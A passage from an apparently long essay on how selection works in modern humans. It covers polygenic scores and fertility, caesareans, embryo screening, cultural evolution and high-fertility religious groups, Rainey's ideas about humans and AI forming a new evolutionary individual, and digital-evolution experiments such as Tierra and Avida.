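Time spent in school explains only part of this. Among women with only the compulsory ten years of education, a score one standard deviation higher was still associated with 0.079 fewer children. Among men with similar scores, those with more education had slightly more children, although men with higher scores had fewer.

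These effects can go straight into the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Because the score has a variance of 1, the selection differential S is the effect on the number of children divided by the average number of children. Women averaged 2.84 children and men 2.73, so

S (women) = −0.084 / 2.84 = −0.030

S (men) = −0.054 / 2.73 = −0.020

A child gets half its genes from each parent, so both parents count equally and the combined S is −0.025 standard deviations. The score is a sum over DNA variants, and children's scores on average equal the mean of their parents' scores. Its h² is therefore 1, and R is also −0.025 per generation. Parents were about 29 on average when their children were born, so the predicted fall is 0.0087 standard deviations per decade. Kong and colleagues raise this to 0.0104 because people with high scores also have their children later and so add descendants more slowly.

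The measured scores agree with this prediction. Among Icelanders born from 1940 onwards, the average score fell by 0.0122 per decade, with a standard error of 0.0024. The decline looks steeper, at 0.0182 per decade, when people born from 1910 are included. But people with higher scores live longer, and many of the older Icelanders with low scores had already died by the time the team collected its samples, between 1998 and 2014.

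The consequences for intelligence tests are much less certain. In 1,577 Icelanders, one standard deviation of the score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline amounts to about 0.04 points per decade. The often-quoted figure of 0.3 points depends on assuming that all the variants affecting education explain 30% of its variation, and that the unmeasured variants have effects on fertility and IQ similar to those of the measured ones. Even that decline would be a tenth as fast as the rise in test scores between 1932 and 1978, estimated at 3 points per decade in a meta-analysis.

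### Britain, the United States and Estonia

The direction of selection in Iceland matches results from larger countries. Among about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953, people with more of the genetic variants associated with education had fewer children. This selection was equivalent to losing about a month and a half of schooling per generation. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people of European ancestry. They used each person's number of siblings to extend the analysis back to the parents' generation. In both generations, scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children.

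Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found this pattern mainly among people of lower socioeconomic status, younger parents, people with more sexual partners and people not living with a partner. In their explanation, a trait that raises wages makes children more affordable but also increases the earnings lost to each hour of childcare. According to the University of East Anglia's account of the research (UEA, 2022), the second effect is stronger at low incomes. If this is right, the wage structure and the price of childcare are part of the selective environment, and changing either could change which variants spread.

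*Natural Selection in Modern Humans* quotes a study of three generations of Americans that estimates a decline of 0.6 IQ points per generation, somewhat less than the extrapolated figure for Iceland. Selection against traits associated with education began well before the American welfare state, which rules out the popular explanation that the welfare state caused it. Selection on health-related traits was often about as strong.

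Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, analysed Estonia's register of its whole population for people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout this period, on average 0.4 more than women with university-level education and nearly one more among those born in 1959. Among men born since the 1950s, however, the most educated had the most children. A genetic variant that increased education in both sexes would then lose copies through daughters and gain them through sons. The register often lacks the father's name, and if it misses poorly educated fathers most often, it exaggerates the advantage of educated men.

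Meitern and Hõrak have no genetic data, but their results show how far behaviour can move against selection. Among women with university-level education, mothers whose first birth came one standard deviation later had 0.14 fewer children relative to the average. Assuming the Framingham heritability of 0.18 and equal selection on men, the breeder's equation predicts that age at first birth would fall by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, or about six weeks if the standard deviation is five years. But the average age at first birth in this group rose from 24.4 years among women born in 1966 to 27.4 among those born in 1977.

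Kong and colleagues suspected that the education score partly reflects long-term planning and a willingness to wait for rewards. The newest genetic evidence fits this suspicion. In *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, Fieder and Huber (2026) studied 2,713 men and 2,980 women in Wisconsin and found that people with a genetic tendency to prefer immediate rewards had lower scores for education and for age at first birth. However, a correlation between scores doesn't show that impatience leads people to have children earlier.

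### Family, class and genetic scores

Researchers build a polygenic score by finding variants that are more common in people with more of a trait. If a variant is more common in wealthy families, researchers can mistake some of the effect of money on schooling for an effect of the variant. Comparing siblings removes most of this error, because they grow up in the same family but inherit different variants from the same parents. The large studies of fertility mostly compare people from different families.

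This affects the explanation for the change in frequency more than the measurement of it. Kong and colleagues have good evidence that the variants in their score became rarer in Iceland. But if some of those variants merely mark descent from a social class that began to have smaller families, they would become rarer even without affecting education or fertility, just as selection for deep roots can make a plant population taller. This selection would last only as long as the class kept having smaller families and kept its distinctive ancestry.

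Icelanders spent more years in school during the decades when their average score fell, so a lower score doesn't mean less education either. Kari Stefansson, one of the researchers, said in the Progress Educational Trust's *Education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* that better schools could keep raising the level of education despite the genetic trend. Kong and colleagues describe the selection as an interaction between genes and environment, whose strength and even direction would change in a different society.

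Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, warn against using findings like these to support ranking races, as readers have sometimes done. They argue that genetic data do not divide humanity into races, and that researchers developed models of genes and culture partly to answer claims that genes fix human differences. The Icelandic result concerns fertility differences within one population over 80 years. It does not show why two populations differ in education or test scores, because their schools, wealth and history differ too.

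### Low fertility as a disequilibrium

These studies all concern which people have more children, while the disequilibrium Bostrom describes concerns the low average number of children. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for the children that followed left descendants without needing to want a large family. Contraceptives allow people to have sex without having children. Bostrom expects selection to favour a desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. If either trait is heritable, it should spread until fertility is high again.

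Bostrom cites some evidence that selection can still act on human fertility. In a population that had long been at equilibrium, selection would have removed most of the inherited variation in fertility, leaving little beyond what new mutations supply, but he cites research that found a larger genetic influence than this. He also cites a finding that university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of education. If fertility recovered, he thinks population growth could outpace economic growth and push average income down towards subsistence.

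The Framingham heritability gives a rough idea of how fast selection could raise fertility. In a population that averages 1.5 children per person, with a variance of 1.5, the selection differential for family size is the variance divided by the mean, or 1 child. With a heritability of 0.09, average fertility rises by 0.09 children per generation and takes about seven generations, or 200 years, to reach 2.1, the replacement level when mortality is low. If genes affect family size only in women, as the near-zero estimate for men suggests, the rise takes about twice as long.

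More detailed models give different answers about whether the recovery will come. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) starts from the United Nations' population forecasts, which assume that countries whose birth rates have fallen will settle near a constant long-term level of fertility. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with heritable fertility. In their model, children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly inherit the tendency to have large families, so fertility rises and the world's population exceeds the UN forecasts.

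Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled fertility as something people acquire from their parents and the rest of society. If only one new lifestyle lowers fertility, the average eventually recovers, because people who resist the lifestyle have more children and tend to pass on their resistance. But if new lifestyles keep appearing, each can lower fertility again among the descendants of people who resisted the last one, and low fertility can persist indefinitely. The model's inheritance is cultural, but the same reasoning applies to genes. A temperament that led to large families when the alternative was factory work may not do so when the alternative is a long university education.

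So far, the conditions that affect fertility seem to keep changing. Estonian fertility was the lowest in the world in 1950, but by the late 1980s it was higher than in any major region of Europe. Meitern and Hõrak attribute the rise partly to a housing shortage, since married couples with children had a much better chance of getting a state flat. Women and men born in 1958 and 1959 had 0.3 or 0.4 more children than those born in 1927, a change about four times as large as the genetic response calculated above. Fertility then fell again among people born in the 1960s. In South Korea, it dropped to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. A few decades of decline can't refute a model whose effects build up over centuries. But Bostrom's prediction holds technology and social organisation constant, and both have changed much faster than selection could respond.

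### Caesarean birth

Contraception changes selection through people's decisions, whereas a caesarean section prevents deaths directly. Before the surgery became safe, a baby too large for its mother's pelvis often died during birth, and so did the mother. Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues asked why selection had not made this mismatch rarer in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (2016).

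Their model considers the size of the baby relative to the mother's pelvis. Fitness rises gradually with relative size, because larger newborns survive better and a narrow pelvis may have advantages of its own, but it drops abruptly at the point where the baby no longer fits. Relative size follows a bell curve, which has no such sharp cutoff. Selection therefore favors an average that leaves a small share of babies too large for the mother's pelvis, because a lower average would make too many others smaller than is best for them.

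Caesareans remove the drop but leave the gradual advantage of larger size. The team therefore predicted that regular use of the operation had already increased the rate of mismatch by 10–20%. A simplified calculation shows how such an increase could arise. Suppose 3% of births used to lie beyond the edge and all of them failed. Losing the top 3% of a bell curve lowers the average by 0.07 standard deviations each generation. If the average had been stable, the advantage of larger size must have raised it by the same amount. Once surgery saves every case, only the selection for larger size remains. With a heritability of 0.5, the average then rises by 0.035 standard deviations per generation. After two generations, about 3.5% of births lie beyond the edge, an increase of 17%.

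The prediction depends heavily on the calculation's inputs. Not every obstructed birth was fatal, and modern care of small newborns weakens the advantage of being large that drives the predicted change. Diet affects both the size of babies and the growth of girls' pelvises, so mismatch could become more common without genetic change. The team inferred the increase from the model and did not observe pelvises narrowing or inherited birth size rising.

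The model also cannot explain why caesareans are now so common. In the United States they rose from under 5% of births in the mid-1960s to about a third, mostly because doctors and patients chose the operation more readily. An evolutionary increase from 3% to 3.5% would be hard to detect within such a large change, even with good records of the reason for each operation.

### Embryo screening

Embryo screening lets parents choose among genetic variants before pregnancy. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and clinics have long tested them for single-gene diseases. By 2025 American companies including Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling polygenic scores for embryos, mainly to estimate the risk of common diseases and in some cases to estimate height or intelligence.

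Choosing embryos by genetic score could have a large genetic effect compared with ordinary selection. The variance in scores among embryos from the same parents is about half that of the general population, so their standard deviation is about 0.71 of the population's. The highest of five random values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos therefore raises the child's expected score by 1.16 × 0.71, or 0.82 population standard deviations. The decline in education scores that Kong and colleagues found in Iceland is about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If parents chose this way for one birth in 28, using the same education score, they would offset that decline.

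The effect on the child is much smaller than the effect on the score. With a score that explains 3.74% of the variation in education, as the Icelandic one did, that 0.82 becomes 0.16 standard deviations of education, or six to seven months of school. Even this is too high if part of the score's predictive power comes from family wealth, since all the embryos would grow up in the same household. Newer scores predict better but have the same weakness. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 cm of height or 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. The study also examined 28 large families whose children had grown up, and in five of them the child with the highest score for height was shorter than the family's average.

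IVF accounts for less than 3% of births in the United States, and only some of those parents buy polygenic scores for their embryos. Many also have too few healthy embryos to have much choice. Parents would have to choose in the same direction for generations to shift a population, and most buyers so far want to avoid particular diseases. Their choices will also depend on which scores companies offer, and companies revise these whenever a larger genetic study appears.

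## Whether culture is also a lineage of its own

Dairying, contraceptives and embryo screening change which people leave descendants or which genetic variants those descendants carry. But people also inherit such practices from one another, and some spread more widely than others. Fogarty and Otto (2024) argue in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* that culture is a system of inheritance in its own right, and that treating it as part of the human environment misses this. The claim that culture extends natural selection can therefore mean either that culture helps to select human genes or that customs and ideas form lineages that undergo selection themselves.

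The two meanings give different results when a practice spreads even though its followers have fewer children. Suppose that 100 people in a village of 1,000 follow a custom of small families and marry one another. Their couples have two children each, and other couples have four. The 100 followers leave 100 children and the other 900 people leave 1,800. If the followers' children all keep the custom, and 20% of the other children pick it up from teachers or friends, the custom has 460 followers in a generation of 1,900. It has spread from 10% of villagers to 24%, but only 5% of the new generation are descended from its original followers. Any gene variant that was more common among those followers than among other villagers has become rarer.

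*Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) lists reduced fertility among the outcomes that cultural evolution can produce even though they are bad for the individual's genes.

### Dual inheritance theory

In dual inheritance theory, each person inherits through two systems, genes and culture, which follow different rules and affect each other. Its models go back to 1973 and borrow heavily from population genetics, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*. The best-known version is in Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain that these models extended the genetic ones to include people learning from others besides their parents, and that people may prefer to copy the majority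 or those of high status. Neither preference has a clear parallel in genetic inheritance.

Boyd and Richerson also distinguished two ways in which a better practice can spread. In content bias, people compare existing practices and adopt the one they prefer. Suppose a share p of fishermen use a new knot, and each fisherman who uses the old one looks at one other man's knot. If he sees the new knot, he switches with probability B. The new knot's share then rises by

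Bp(1 − p)

Content bias, like natural selection, requires variation. If B is 0.5, the gain is 12.5 percentage points when half the men use the new knot, 0.5 points when 1% do, and zero when nobody does.

In guided variation, people improve a practice by trial and error and pass on the improved form. If 10% of the men who use the old knot work out the new one, its share rises from zero to 10% even though they had nobody to copy. In the Price equation, content bias belongs to the covariance term because some knots gain more followers than others, while guided variation belongs to the second term because the trait changes between one bearer and the next. Acerbi and Mesoudi say that guided variation is clearly not a form of selection.

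### Whether people copy ideas

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues think that much of culture is not passed on by copying. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can imitate the sound, but because she can't observe the meaning, she has to work out from a terrier in front of her and what she already knows that the word covers every dog and no cats. Similarly, a student taking notes will usually correct a lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking about it, whereas DNA replication would have preserved the mistake as a mutation.

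Traditions can last even if learners rebuild ideas for themselves. Claidière and colleagues argue that people tend to rebuild ideas in similar ways, so different versions converge on what they call attractors. Children hear "red" applied to many shades but settle on nearly the same central shade, because human colour vision is much the same everywhere. The meanings of "crimson" and "indigo" vary more from speaker to speaker. A tradition's survival is therefore poor evidence that people copied it accurately or that selection shaped it.

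Selection can act on ideas that people reconstruct rather than copy exactly, but its effects may not accumulate. Suppose versions of Cinderella average 10 minutes, a length that suits most people's memory, and each new teller shifts the version she heard halfway back toward 10 minutes. Listeners prefer long versions, so the ones retold are on average a minute longer than the ones in circulation. In the first round, this preference raises the average to 11 minutes and retelling brings it back to 10.5. In the second, the average rises to 11.5 and falls to 10.75. It eventually levels off near 11 minutes, however long the preference lasts. With exact copying and a steady supply of new versions, it would rise by a minute every round.

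Acerbi and Mesoudi see no real conflict between the two schools. Parents choose a baby's name from existing names and leave it unchanged, which is close to pure selection, while people mostly reconstruct an oral story when they retell it. Researchers therefore have to determine which process matters more separately for names, stories and tools. Acerbi and Mesoudi object to the broadest use of "attraction", which treats selection as a special case, because the word then covers any directional change in culture. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends the attraction theorists and maintains that people transmit culture chiefly through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, none of which need have faithful reproduction as its function.

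Claidière and colleagues accept that selection doesn't require exact replication, which agrees with Lewontin's conditions. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how much cultural change selection explains. The copying objection is weakest for printed books and computer files, which machines can reproduce without understanding them.

### The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim

Some religious groups pass on their culture mainly from parents to children, as genes are passed on. The Amish, Protestant communities in North America that restrict their use of technology, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024. Their population grew 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years, with very few converts. Israel's Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox Jewish, population grew roughly 4% a year, from about 750,000 in 2009 to about 1.39 million in 2024. Haredi women have more than six children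 on average.

Without converts, a group's growth per generation is the number of surviving children per adult multiplied by the share of those children who stay. The Amish population grows by a factor of about 2.7 over a generation of 28 years, and around 85% of children who grow up Amish join the church as adults. Each adult must therefore raise about 3.2 children, or 6.4 per couple, which fits the six or seven that Amish families commonly have. At that birth rate, the group would stop growing only if retention fell to about a third. The Amish depend on births rather than on converts, as the small-family custom did in the village example, and losing one child in seven to modern society slows their growth only a little.

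What the children inherit is less clear. The Hutterites, who live in communal farming colonies on the North American plains, once had the highest well-documented fertility of any population. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in 1953 that the Hutterite population had grown from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, and that a typical completed family had more than ten children. By the end of the century, Hutterite women were having about half as many. Genetic selection can't explain this fall, because it took only about two generations and selection had favored large families throughout. Hutterites began to marry later and use birth control, but most kept their religion and stayed in their colonies. Loyalty to the group and large families are separate traits, so a group can keep passing on loyalty even as its families get smaller.

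Genes may still be involved in two ways. One is hitchhiking, in which a variant becomes more common because it is passed on alongside something else that is spreading. The Amish descend from a small number of founders, and some variants that are rare elsewhere are more common among them, including one that causes a form of dwarfism. As the Amish grow in number, these variants become more common in North America even though they don't increase family size.

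Departures from the group could also select for readiness to stay. Suppose this trait follows a bell curve and has a heritability of 0.2, and the 15% of people with the least of it leave. Those who remain would average 0.27 standard deviations above the old mean, and their children 0.055. Retention would rise from 85% to about 86% in one generation. The heritability is a guess, since parents devoted to the community probably also raise their children differently, and a family study can't easily separate the effects of genes and upbringing.

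### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, regards groups like these as the likely heirs of the modern world. In essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the norms and values that whole societies share stay adaptive only if there are many distinct cultures and the maladaptive ones fail often enough for others to replace them. The norms and their surroundings must also change slowly enough for this process to keep up.

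Hanson thinks all these conditions have weakened in the past few centuries. Thousands of peasant cultures merged into nations, whose elites now share much of a single world culture. Famine, plague and conquest destroy fewer societies than they once did. Technology changes living conditions faster, and activists change norms deliberately. He calls the result cultural drift, using "drift" more broadly than biologists do, since he includes changes that people campaign for. His main example is low fertility, which he expects to shrink the dominant culture's populations until insular, fertile groups replace them. At its present growth rate, the Amish population would match today's US population in about two centuries.

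Whether a custom is adaptive depends on what "adaptive" means. A custom that gains converts while its followers have few children is succeeding as a cultural lineage, as in the village. Hanson judges norms by whether the societies that hold them survive. His worry makes sense by that standard, because a custom can survive through conversion only while there are outsiders left to convert. But that does not mean the custom has escaped selection.

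Claidière and colleagues' account of attractors holds that shared psychology can keep many traditions stable without selection. If they are right, the weaker selection between societies that Hanson describes need not make every norm drift. But the family size people are drawn to may still be too small to maintain a population. The Hutterites show that an insular group can keep its members and still lose its high birth rate, which counts against Hanson's forecast as well as simple extrapolation. Nobody has measured selection between whole cultures in 1700 and today on a common scale. Waring and Wood conclude from the history of the same societies that selection on cultural groups is becoming more important.

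### Whether culture is replacing genes

Waring and Wood argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance, moving humans toward a transition in individuality. In such a transition, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as parts of a larger unit. Single cells once reproduced independently, for example, but most cells in an animal's body now leave no descendants beyond it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model by Andersson and Czárán that dates a human transition to more than 500,000 years ago, when bands of people with a distinct culture became a kind of proto-organism.

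Several biologists doubt that human groups are distinct and stable enough for selection to act on them as groups. Stearns argued in 2007 that migration keeps groups genetically similar, which weakens selection between them, and Eörs Szathmáry called human group structure too transitory. Waring and Wood reply that these objections concern genetic differences between groups. Immigrants' children can take up the local language and laws, so cultural differences can persist while the genes mix.

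They set out the argument more fully in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint of the theory that they published in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. To compare the speed of the two systems, they divide the breeder's equation by the length of a generation, G:

change per year = h²S / G

The generation time, G, is the age at which people have children for genes, and the time between learning something and passing it on for culture, which can be seconds or decades. With a selection differential of one standard deviation, a heritability of 0.4 and a G of 25 years, genes change by 0.016 standard deviations a year. With the same selection differential, a heritability of 0.1 and a G of one year, culture changes by 0.1 standard deviations a year, about six times as fast.

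One objection to this comparison is that culture is copied too inaccurately. Waring and Wood cite a mutation rate of 11% for cultural traits. If each retelling has an 11% chance of changing an item, only 31% of items survive ten retellings unchanged. They respond that teachers correct mistakes, so heritability can be high where people actively teach. That is plausible for surgery or arithmetic, but much less so for rumours.

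Stone tools stayed almost the same for nearly two million years, probably because early humans had a limited capacity for culture. Later, culture influenced human biology more than biology influenced culture. Models suggest that the human brain tripled in size because larger brains could hold more useful learned information. Menopause may have spread because older women's knowledge helped the young more than further births would have.

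For the present day, Waring and Wood emphasise cultural pre-emption, in which a learned practice solves a problem before selection on genes can. People who digest milk badly take lactase pills, and dentists remove wisdom teeth that don't fit. Caesareans and surrogacy let people have children who otherwise could not. Each solution weakens selection on the genes concerned and makes people more dependent on the institutions that provide it. Kasser and colleagues find the scheme useful for sorting cases by what changes, but note that it is less informative about the mechanisms.

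Waring and Wood propose two indices of how far the transition has gone. The first is the share of inherited differences between people that is due to culture:

T_P = η²_C / (η²_C + η²_G)

Here η²_C and η²_G are the shares of variation in a trait that culture and genes explain. If culture explains 30% and genes 50%, T_P is 0.375. The second index, T_ω, is the share of variation in fitness that lies between groups. If two people in one group have one and three children, and two in another have three and five, the total variance is 2 and the variance between the group averages is 1, so T_ω is 0.5. Both indices should approach 1 as the transition nears completion. Waring and Wood estimate that humans have recently entered the last of three stages but are a long way from finishing it, and they acknowledge that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in human traits. They base this estimate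 on examples, not on calculated values of the indices.

Like heritability, T_P depends on how much people's surroundings differ. If all children in a country began attending equally good schools, T_P for reading would fall, even though they would all now depend on school for learning to read.

Depending on a group is also different from belonging to a larger individual. A health service keeps millions of people alive, but it doesn't produce daughter health services that resemble it. Hutterite colonies come closer to being larger individuals. When a colony grows to around 150 people, it usually buys land and divides in two, and the new colony keeps the parent colony's rules and way of life. Colonies therefore have parents and offspring, which nations mostly lack. Yet a colony multiplies because its members have children. Waring and Wood predict that selection for individual reproduction will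 weaken over the long term, but the fast growth of the Amish and Haredim so far points the other way.

### How AI could join the human lineage

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether something a lineage produces from within itself, such as a tool, could become part of a new evolutionary individual. Humans and AI would form such an individual only if the two together varied, reproduced and passed on their traits as a unit, even if AI had become indispensable to humans.

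A combination doesn't need its own means of reproducing at the start. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Researchers put an even mixture, which looked yellow, into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and used each of the others to start two new wells. In a comparison, they chose the surviving 30 at random. After 35 rounds, green cells had taken over every well in the comparison because they grew faster, while the selected communities still contained both colours. The communities became units of selection only because the researchers reproduced them. Rainey calls this outside support ecological scaffolding, and expects that with enough time the partners would evolve ways to stay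 together without it.

He thought society could do for people and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. If everyone had to carry a device, and each child received one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, a child would inherit a pairing of person and machine. In 2026 he listed this as one of three possible routes.

The first route involves AI systems that persist and improve through retraining but don't reproduce, which broadly describes today's large language models. These systems can change human selection without joining with people to form a new individual. Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that some of the mechanisms are already visible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they point out that AI systems influence whom people choose as partners, and that people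 who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to do without it. An effect on partner choice could change who has children. It would cause selection on genes only if it also favoured the same inherited differences for many generations, which neither Rainey nor Hochberg has shown.

On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, and some form partnerships with humans. The model for these partnerships is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. Partners can have conflicting interests, so a stable association would need ways to punish or exclude those that exploit it.

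The third route is the inherited device, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for a transition. He notes that parents already hand down phones, subscriptions and settings. But inherited devices currently meet his test very poorly. Millions of families use the same few AI models, and a child who gets an assistant usually gets the current version, which is as similar to the neighbours' assistant as to the parents'. The pairings therefore differ little between families, and children hardly inherit those differences. To meet Rainey's test better, families would have to pass on something that outlasts any one model, such as decades of personal records and instructions.

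Businesses might meet the test sooner. Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that if portable AI systems contained all of a firm's routines, training methods and decisions, its owners could copy them elsewhere and recruit new people to work with them. The new firm would resemble its parent, as a new Hutterite colony does, but the owners could create it without waiting for children to grow up. Competition could then favour the firms whose copies were most reliable, and these firms would tend to keep the workers who complied best with the AI's routines.

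Rainey warns that having created AI might not give humans control of such a unit. The complex cell arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a similar division of labour, with humans providing energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Hochberg does not find this necessarily threatening, since past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole is weak evidence that its parts fare well, and humans, unlike mitochondria, have interests that could be harmed.

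The new unit would not have to think as one, either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual from a cognitive one, which maintains and revises a shared picture of events over time. The paper finds that AI commonly supports human thinking today, but that nobody has demonstrated such a shared picture between a person and a machine. A firm that copied itself could undergo selection without a shared picture of this kind.

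## What experiments with self-copying programs show

Rainey's self-copying firms are hypothetical, but for more than thirty years researchers have watched programs copy themselves and evolve. Their experiments test premise 4, that digital copies can vary, leave unequal numbers of further copies and pass their variations on. Researchers can also save every ancestor and rerun the same history with one condition changed, which they can't do with human populations.

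### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. He started it with one program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, that only copied itself. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length from them, reserves a block of memory that long and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor time and repeats the process.

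Variation comes from errors. Tierra flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so roughly 3–8% of the ancestor's copies contain a mistake. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate, and occasionally executes an instruction slightly incorrectly. Memory holds only 60,000 instructions. Once it is about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts removing programs, usually the oldest first, although programs that cause errors are removed sooner. A program that copies itself faster or more reliably therefore leaves more descendants, which inherit its code.

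Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop could execute in well under an hour. One kind can arise from a single error. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If 1100 changes to 1110, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine. Tierra lets programs execute but not overwrite one another's code, so these offspring can use the copying routine of a nearby host. They have little more than half as much code to copy as the host, so they multiply faster when Tierra gives every program the same processor time.

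If hosts become rare, most parasites can't find a copying routine and die off, and the hosts recover. Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite later overcame it. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. These programs drove the parasites extinct and were then replaced by 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs. 27-instruction cheats then exploited them.

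Ray designed none of these relationships, but he wrote the ancestor and chose how processor time depended on a program's length, which determined whether selection favoured short or long programs.

### Avida

The physicist Chris Adami says in *Digital Evolution* that Tierra was a proof of concept and that he wanted a system for controlled experiments. In 1993 he and two colleagues created Avida, in which programs can gain extra processor time by performing calculations. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, researchers define these calculations and set the consequences of performing them.

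In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to test whether selection could produce a complicated ability from a program that could only copy itself. Each population began as 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions on a grid. Copies averaged 0.225 mutations, and every new program replaced its parent or a neighbour.

The team rewarded nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, and a program must execute it at least five times to perform EQU. Performing a function multiplies a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the minimum number of NAND operations the function needs. The multiplier is 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for EQU. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets about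 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. Most advantages in human evolution are far smaller, so Avida is a poor guide to how fast humans evolve.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which programs could build EQU. They failed despite trying more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards.

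Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population step by step. Counting only programs that differed from their parents, EQU first appeared in the 111th program along the line of descent. It depended on 35 of that program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it had disabled NAND, an easy function, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Only two programs ever had this damaged version, and the eventual winners all descended from them.

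Some readers might object that Lenski and colleagues rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that no single one was essential. This is a good answer to the claim that selection can't build complex abilities, but it doesn't show that an environment nobody designed for the purpose would reward the right steps.

### Survival of the flattest

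Avida also produced clear evidence that the fastest copier doesn't always win. Claus Wilke, Adami and three colleagues reported the experiment in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001). They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program in the low-mutation population evolved to copy itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

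The team then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The fast program won when mutations were rare, but in all 12 pairs the slow one won once mutations were common enough. Mutations did less damage to the slow programs, so more of their descendants still worked.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the fast program makes three copies in the time the slow one makes two, and that mutations ruin 80% of the fast program's mutant copies but only 30% of the slow one's. If a share m of all copies mutate, the numbers of working copies are

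fast: 3(1 − 0.8m)

slow: 2(1 − 0.3m)

When m is 0.2, the fast program leaves 2.52 working copies and the slow one leaves 1.88. When m is 0.8, the fast program leaves 1.08 and the slow one leaves 1.52. The slow program leaves more working copies than the fast one once m exceeds about 0.56.

Caltech, where Wilke worked, compared the fast type to a group on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction leads steeply down, and the slow type to a group on lower but flatter ground. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that selection for robustness can be stronger than selection for copying speed, so that a population's average fitness rises while its members copy themselves more slowly. Harris derives this effect from the second term of the Price equation.

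### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a self-copying program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with random code instead and gave the programs no goal or reward. They generated 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a simple language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of these copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the system joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and splits the result in two. Programs can rewrite themselves and their partners, so a program reproduces when it copies its own code over its partner's.

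Self-copying programs took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds, and about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. Few runs can have begun with a self-copier, because only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. When the researchers added one handwritten self-copier at the start, 22% of runs had a takeover in that time. Even a working self-copier therefore usually died out, often because another program overwrote it before it could spread.

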